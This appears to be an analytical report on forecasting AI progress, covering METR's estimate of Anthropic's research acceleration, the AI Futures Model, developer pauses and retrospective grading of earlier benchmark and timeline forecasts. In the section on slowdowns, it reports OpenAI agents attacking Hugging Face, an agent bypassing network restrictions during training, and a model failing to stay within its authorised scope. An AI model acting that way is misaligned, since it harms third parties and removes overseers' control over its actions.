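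Direct evidence on how much AI adds to research labour is inconsistent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times, and METR's experiment with software developers, which found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) thinks its experiment underestimated the effect, because many developers declined to take part if it meant doing some work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

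Survey answers about how much AI speeds up work are probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain as meaning that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in one, and calls an effect that large very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up.

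To avoid relying on self-reports, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. But AI-written code can be longer than necessary, so this condition may not hold. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

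### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study, published on 5 November 2026, tried to measure the pace of progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

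In the main published measurement, progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR combined this with other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

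If Anthropic kept up twice the old pace for the 704 days until the election, it would make as much progress as in 3.9 years at the old pace. At 1.3 times the old pace it would make 2.5 years' worth, and at 3 times, 5.8. Applying this speed-up to the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reportedly found in November would probably count much of the acceleration twice, because that figure comes from recent models.

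METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. According to 80,000 Hours, the reasoning is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it has lasted. The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits this explanation. But other things changed at the same time, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

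Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, with some early signs of independent contributions. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

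#### How much depends on unreleased models

The data include three models that Anthropic had not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Zvi accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the released models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument about the index. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. He puts the acceleration at about 1.4 times after allowing for that gain. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may be right, but readers cannot check that evidence.

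METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analysis choices. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The figure for all developers is arguably more relevant to projecting the frontier in 2028, since another company could have the best model by then.

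The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns, according to Infobae, that the index could overstate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. But the estimate could prove too low for the coming years if AI takes over more research tasks.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent significant further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Those 12 months also end about a year before the election.

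#### What Anthropic kept out of the report

Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence under an agreement that let it redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so add to the risks that concern METR.

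Future assessments may be more open. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model design. McCandlish said the acceleration study was separate from Anthropic's commitment to host such evaluators.

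### Anthropic's threshold and the strength of the loop

Anthropic has a warning threshold for this risk, which it crosses when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2 and that it considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

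In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main study, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

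The September assessment, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which is compatible with METR's figure of about 2. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based this on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

A September 2026 paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham found that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's result doesn't contradict this, because in the second example above, each doubling takes longer than the last however large AI's contribution is. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to find that the acceleration keeps growing without faster growth in compute or staff. METR thinks the acceleration may be growing, but one year of faster progress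 is not enough to establish that.

### The AI Futures Model before and after November

The AI Futures Project's model combines compute growth and the research loop in one simulation. It has three stages:

- The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, when AI can do all of a company's coding.
- The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. At that point the company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI.
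- The third projects how quickly AI improves itself once it no longer needs human researchers. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others the process fizzles out until more compute arrives.

The model uses the same formulas throughout. In each simulated run, it draws values for its parameters, such as how much a shortage of experiment compute slows research, and then calculates how labour, compute and AI assistance raise effective compute over time. Many runs produce a range of dates for each milestone.

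The model must translate effective compute into milestones, and until August 2026 it used METR's time horizons to do this for the Automated Coder. Lifland and his co-authors considered this a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. In August they added two alternatives: company revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

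A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

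The same calculation gives about May 2027 with a current uplift of 4, as in the staff survey, and a doubling time of 3.5 months. It gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04, the low end of METR's experiment, and a doubling time of five months. Published figures for current uplift can therefore put the date before or after the election.

#### The problem of free parameters

Structural models can be criticised for having too many free parameters, which are values that modellers must choose because no data settle them. With enough free parameters, a model can produce almost any date, and its detail makes the result look better supported than it is. According to the 2025 description of the AI Futures Model, only some of its values are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

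The history of the forecast supports this criticism. In December 2025, a redesign of the model moved its authors' median for fully automated coding three to five years later than in the AI 2027 version. They acknowledged that the model changes had affected their views more than new evidence had. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027, while Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070.

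The modellers reply that forecasters without a model still make these guesses but keep them in their heads. With a published model, critics can see each assumption and change it. This is a fair defence of modelling, but it doesn't make a precise date any more reliable.

#### A result with a forecast probability below 4%

The August forecast did allow a test. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that METR's report implies AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. A similar figure can be derived from METR's central figures by crediting AI with 80% of a twofold speed-up on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI's contribution would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or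 more by November 2026.

Such an acceleration would require AI to add a great deal of research labour. Suppose that half of all progress comes from adding compute, which AI assistance doesn't change, and the other half from algorithmic research, where doubling the pace takes four times the labour. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). That would take 2.4², or about 5.8, times the labour.

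Before the report, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After it, all the authors expected one during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their separate calculations gave these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
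| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research Claude automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

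All of these dates fall before the election, but several of the methods draw on Anthropic's data and staff reports. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if its recent index scores exaggerate its progress, several of the dates are too early.

The last row relies on runs that were unlikely under the model. If fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs match, the new median depends on unusual combinations of parameters, many of which are guesses. In the typical matching run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's November tests, in which its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later.

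Selecting runs at exactly 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. If METR were five times as likely to publish such a report when the acceleration is 1.7 or more as when it is lower, a prior probability of 4% would rise to only 17%. To reach 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely. Anyone who raises their probability further than their estimate of this ratio justifies must also have lost confidence in the 4% prior.

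The authors had good reason to lose some confidence. Their December 2025 forecasts were longer partly because they had lowered the speed-up they expected from AI before it could do all the coding, and METR's finding suggests they lowered it too far. They have looked for the cause in the model's parameters and structure but have reached no firm conclusion. Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies risks from AI, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong.

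If METR is right, the model was wrong within three months about the quantity that most affects the rest of its forecast. Its new dates extend up to two years ahead and depend on the same poorly understood feedback loop, so they are better read as scenarios in which AI's help keeps growing than as measured odds for 2028. The older forecasts call for the same caution because they assigned almost no probability to the acceleration METR reports.

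### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August, Lifland and his co-authors made their forecasts conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast also has to include the chance of a slowdown:

P(reached) = P(no slowdown) · P(reached if none) + P(slowdown) · P(reached despite it)

For example, suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving before the election if progress doesn't slow and a 20% chance if it does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. A reader who took 60% as the overall probability would overestimate it by 12 percentage points, even if every number were correct.

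This became a practical concern in 2026. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, after an agent bypassed network restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only with further safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November, however, Epoch AI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

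Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic itself continued training and completed Model 4 in September or October.

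Short pauses like these hardly change a projection to 2028. If the horizon doubles every 122 days, a complete two-week stop makes the horizon 8% shorter on election day. A six-month stop would reduce the projected 22 working months to about eight. These figures assume that all leading developers stop together and later resume at the same rate. If only one company stops, its rivals can keep advancing the frontier. A company that stops training may continue buying chips and developing methods, which would let it catch up quickly afterwards.

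A conditional forecast is also harder to score, because someone has to decide whether a slowdown was "substantial". If developers stopped for six months in 2027 and the Superhuman AI Researcher did not arrive that year, the November forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met. The forecasters are campaigning for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and if they succeed, their date will go untested.

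Public benchmark records can also mislead when a company withholds a model for safety reasons. The records stop rising for a time, even if the company's internal capabilities keep improving, and outsiders could mistake this for slower technical progress. When the company releases the model months later, the records can jump even without a sudden advance in research.

A delay in releasing models matters more when progress is faster. If the best released model is six months behind the best internal one, the internal model's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long with a seven-month doubling time, and about 3.2 times as long with a 3.6-month doubling time. If AI keeps speeding up research while companies take longer to release their models, public data will understate the best models' capabilities by more on election day than it does now.

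## How earlier projections turned out

Forecasters have been predicting AI milestones for specific dates since the late 2010s, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. The AI Futures Model's miss in November 2026 is the latest case. Some earlier forecasts greatly underestimated progress, some were close, and a few greatly overestimated it.

### What a fair test needs

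A forecast can be scored only if it names a number and a date. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, published a scenario for the years up to 2026. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten judged that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. That is impressive, but two readers may grade the scenario differently, because a sympathetic reader can match a story to events in many ways.

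The measure also has to stay the same until the forecast comes due. OSWorld tests AI models on simple computer tasks. According to Epoch AI, most of its tasks changed in July 2025, and a tenth of them rely on live data from the web. People who forecast OSWorld scores at the start of that year therefore got results from a different test than the one they had in mind.

Some forecasts cannot be scored because the measure they depend on is discontinued. AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April.

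A forecast's error is hard to judge without a simple baseline, usually either no change or a continuation of the recent trend. An error of 10 percentage points compares well if assuming no change would have missed by 40. A forecast that can't beat these baselines adds nothing useful. Forecasters should also give ranges, because a single number doesn't show how sure they were. If they are well calibrated, about 80% of their 80% intervals contain the true value.

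### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two were MATH, which contains competition maths problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tested whether models could recognise actions in videos, and objects in images altered to fool them. Forecasters predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark.

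*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared forecasts of AI progress with the results. The best MATH score when the forecasters began was 6.9%. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of their probability distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected, while resistance to altered images improved more slowly than expected.

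The forecasters missed the MATH score by 38 points, only slightly better than the 43-point miss that would have come from assuming no change. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and models had already reached around the 75th percentile of that forecast in 2022.

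A model called Minerva set the record MATH score on the day the forecasts came due, raising the best score from about 7% to 50%. If its developers had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high rather than too low. The timing of a single result can therefore make a forecaster look pessimistic or optimistic.

Forecasts for the second year were better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU in June 2023. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the distributions he had registered the previous July. Metaculus, a website that combines many users' predictions, did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters had predicted.

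Steinhardt had also listed the sources he expected to drive gains on MATH. He could easily imagine an improvement of 14 points from sources such as better prompting and more specialised training data. The actual gain was about 18 points. He attributed much of it to sources he had listed, but he had forgotten that bigger models usually also learn from more data. His number was right and so was part of his reasoning, which is better evidence of skill than a correct number alone.

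### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress. The starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath in the table include the results of OpenAI's o3.

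| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
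| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

All five median benchmark forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, though by only two points on SWE-bench Verified. The 80% intervals for the benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time on average, so this group was not overconfident about them. It also did not underestimate benchmark progress by much.

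Respondents' largest miss was on Cybench. Few of those who explained their answers had extrapolated the existing trend, and many expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of its questions were faulty, so it doubted that these had held scores down. OpenAI's later audit found faults in at least 16% of the problems, which makes it more plausible that they did.

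The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct starting figure for the three companies was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Todd's review

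The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026.

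| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of the panel), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
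| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most other panellists', but both were far too low. He had also predicted that FrontierMath would reach 97% in 2030. Rising from 32% to 97% in four years means gaining about 1.1 log-odds units a year. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the score rose by about 3.2 units, roughly four times as fast.

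The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting several months later, expected a lower score for the end of 2026. This gap may partly reflect different starting figures rather than different forecasting skill. AI Digest gave respondents OpenAI's own result of about 24% for o3, while the best score in Epoch AI's tests of the same model was 18.7%.

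The panel's forecast for the time horizon resembles a continuation of the slower, long-term trend. GPT-5's 50% horizon in August 2025 was 138 minutes on METR's original tasks. The 80% horizon was typically a fifth of the 50% horizon at the time, which implies about 28 minutes. If that doubled every 210 days, the average since 2019, it would reach 2.5 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 135 days, the rate for 2025 alone, it would reach 6.4 hours. Most panellists' forecasts were near the lower figure, and Todd's was near the higher one.

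Todd gives that choice as the main reason for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older trend. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. On a log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and became more accurate.

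The outcomes of three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated intervals. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, so his forecasts may not all have been cautious.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, and says it has since solved hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm the prize solution, so the forecast has not formally resolved. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas.

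### Forecasts of two years and more

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered forecasting questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

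| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters on all four. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the superforecasters' general skill had not carried over to AI.

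Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat either of two simple baselines, no change and a continued trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours the no-change baseline. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but not that it beat the trend baseline. These results are a reason to start projections to November 2028 from the trend line and to require good evidence before departing from it.

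Steinhardt's contest is one of the few tests of projections made almost four years ahead. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected a MATH score of just over 50% in June 2025. Steinhardt found this surprisingly high, since models then scored 6.9% and most people would score below 50%. Models reached that score in June 2022, three years early.

### Trend lines without judgement

Extrapolating a trend avoids some of these errors because it doesn't depend on judging how hard a test looks. In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended METR's chart and predicted that models would be able to work through eight-hour tasks on their own by mid-2026. Starting from GPT-5's 138 minutes, that required the horizon to double about every six months.

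Whether his projection came true depends on how often a model must finish a task before it "can" do it. At 50% reliability, he was too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, although METR had by then switched to its revised tasks, on which GPT-5 also scored higher than it had on the original ones. His projection was too early if the standard is 80% reliability, because the best measured horizon that spring was about four hours.

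Other short extrapolations also came close. The SWE-bench forecast for early 2026 was a few points too high, and the capability index a year after GPT-5 was about three points above the projected line. The best-known failure over a longer period is OpenAI's "AI and Compute", whose trend broke around the time OpenAI published it. METR's 2025 projection of month-long tasks is for a date that has not yet arrived.

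Cotra's Biological Anchors report combined several trends with judgement to estimate when developers could afford enough compute for human-level AI. It is too early to test its median estimate of around 2050, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a review by John Crox to compare the growth rates behind that estimate with later data from Epoch AI.

Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close, though she ignored the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was to assume that algorithmic progress would bring gains of about 30% a year, while the later estimate was a factor of 3 a year. Over five years, that difference alone multiplies effective compute by (3 / 1.3)^5, or about 65. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other main component.

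A rough calculation shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress alone can move a distant date. If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year, Epoch AI's figure in that comparison, effective compute grows 4.7 times a year with her algorithmic rate and 10.8 times with the later one. A gap that takes 30 years to close at the slower rate takes about 19.5 years at the faster one, which moves a date of 2050 to around 2040.

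Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, but apparently not because of this calculation. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader quotes her as saying the change came mostly from further thought and discussion, not from events. Davidson's later version of the model moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by adding AI's contribution to research. The same error would have mattered less for a target two years away. Using an annual growth factor of 1.3 instead of 3 over 704 days makes effective compute five times too low.

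### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario made numerical predictions for dates throughout 2025 and beyond. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the first year of their AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, giving the quantitative predictions a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that progress was half as fast.

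In the scenario, companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after its publication. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, about six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

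For other items, the grade depends on what counts as the scenario's prediction. The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed. But the chart they originally published contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and the time horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

The measure used to grade the item on AI's speed-up of research also changed. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its start. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project accepted that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

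The overall result also depends on whether one averages categories or individual predictions. Suppose one category contains four predictions, all on pace (1.0), and another contains a single prediction at 0.4. Averaging the categories gives 0.7, while averaging the five predictions gives 0.88. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category and got 58 to 66%, which they rounded to "roughly 65%". Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

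In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. Todd, citing their August update, gives 70 to 90%. These later figures cover more months, so the rise could reflect faster progress in 2026, better information about 2025, or both. They did all the grading of their own scenario, and some items, such as the size of the largest training run, rest on their guesses about what companies keep secret.

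The multiplier matters for November 2028 because, in the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the scenario's timeline, starting from April 2025, gives these dates.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Superintelligence would come before the election only at a pace above about 77%. That is inside the latest range, so the choice between averaging by category and averaging by prediction could determine whether the projected date falls before or after the election. But a pace measured mostly on benchmarks and revenue doesn't show that the later, untested steps of the scenario will happen at all. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, they projected that, at the same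 65% pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In February 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded AI's contribution to the pace of research as behind the scenario's schedule. In November, they calculated that METR's estimate for Anthropic would put it five months ahead.

### Predictions that ran too fast

Heads of AI companies have more often been too optimistic. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The 90% forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole, where AI was still writing well under that share in September.

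Anthropic came closer to his figure, though later than he predicted. In the second quarter of 2026, about a year after his prediction, its contributors merged eight times as much code as they once had. If they still wrote as much by hand as before that increase, AI wrote about 88% of the total.

The percentage also depends on what people count. If AI drafts 900 lines and people write 100, but the team discards half of the AI's lines, then AI wrote 90% of the code drafted and 82% of the code kept. Neither figure measures how much of a programmer's work AI has taken over, since people may use the time saved to plan and check. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast roughly fits this rule if it is judged by Anthropic's own code.

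The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a better-known mistake in 2016, when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. It did not, and the profession is still growing. In a June 2026 interview, quoted at length in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton called the prediction "way early". He explained that cheaper readings had led hospitals to perform more scans, and that radiologists do much more than read them. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans.

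Hinton adds that regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. His forecast was much better about the technology than about the profession. Most of the forecasts that proved too slow concerned tests with a fixed score, whereas Hinton and Amodei predicted how much work people would hand over to AI.

### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

Todd's claim covers the 18 months to October 2026, and the evidence for those months is strong on mathematics, programming tests and revenue. The evidence is weaker over a longer period and a wider set of questions.

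*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, since the true values were spread evenly across the predicted distributions. But on individual topics, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could be chance.

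Some of those questions had little to do with AI capabilities. One group concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most forecasts also came due before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. The tournament is therefore a poor guide to how large forecasting errors are today, but it shows that forecasters in this field can be too optimistic about some quantities and too pessimistic about others.

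The forecasts that did run low are also less independent than their number suggests. Steinhardt's contest, Metaculus and the 2022 tournament all used MATH and MMLU, and both AI Digest and the LEAP panel asked about FrontierMath. A single advance, such as the arrival of reasoning models, raises scores on many tests at once. If n forecasts have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ between them, they carry about as much information as

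n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. A long list of benchmarks on which everybody was too slow may come down to one or two surprises.

The choice of questions also matters. Organisers tend to ask about benchmarks that developers are trying to improve and that still have room to rise. A score of 2% can climb by 90 points but can hardly fall, so large surprises can only be upward. But selection doesn't explain everything. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, which suggests the researchers hadn't picked a test that looked close to being solved.

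The participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. The low forecasts for AI benchmarks therefore seem to reflect something specific to AI rather than general pessimism about technology, most likely the change of trend in 2024 and the sudden jumps that came with new methods.

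Forecasts of broad economic effects have mostly been right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. This is weak evidence of skill, because assuming no change would have given the same answer. It shows that these forecasters could distinguish higher test scores from economic change, but not whether they could predict when large economic effects will begin.

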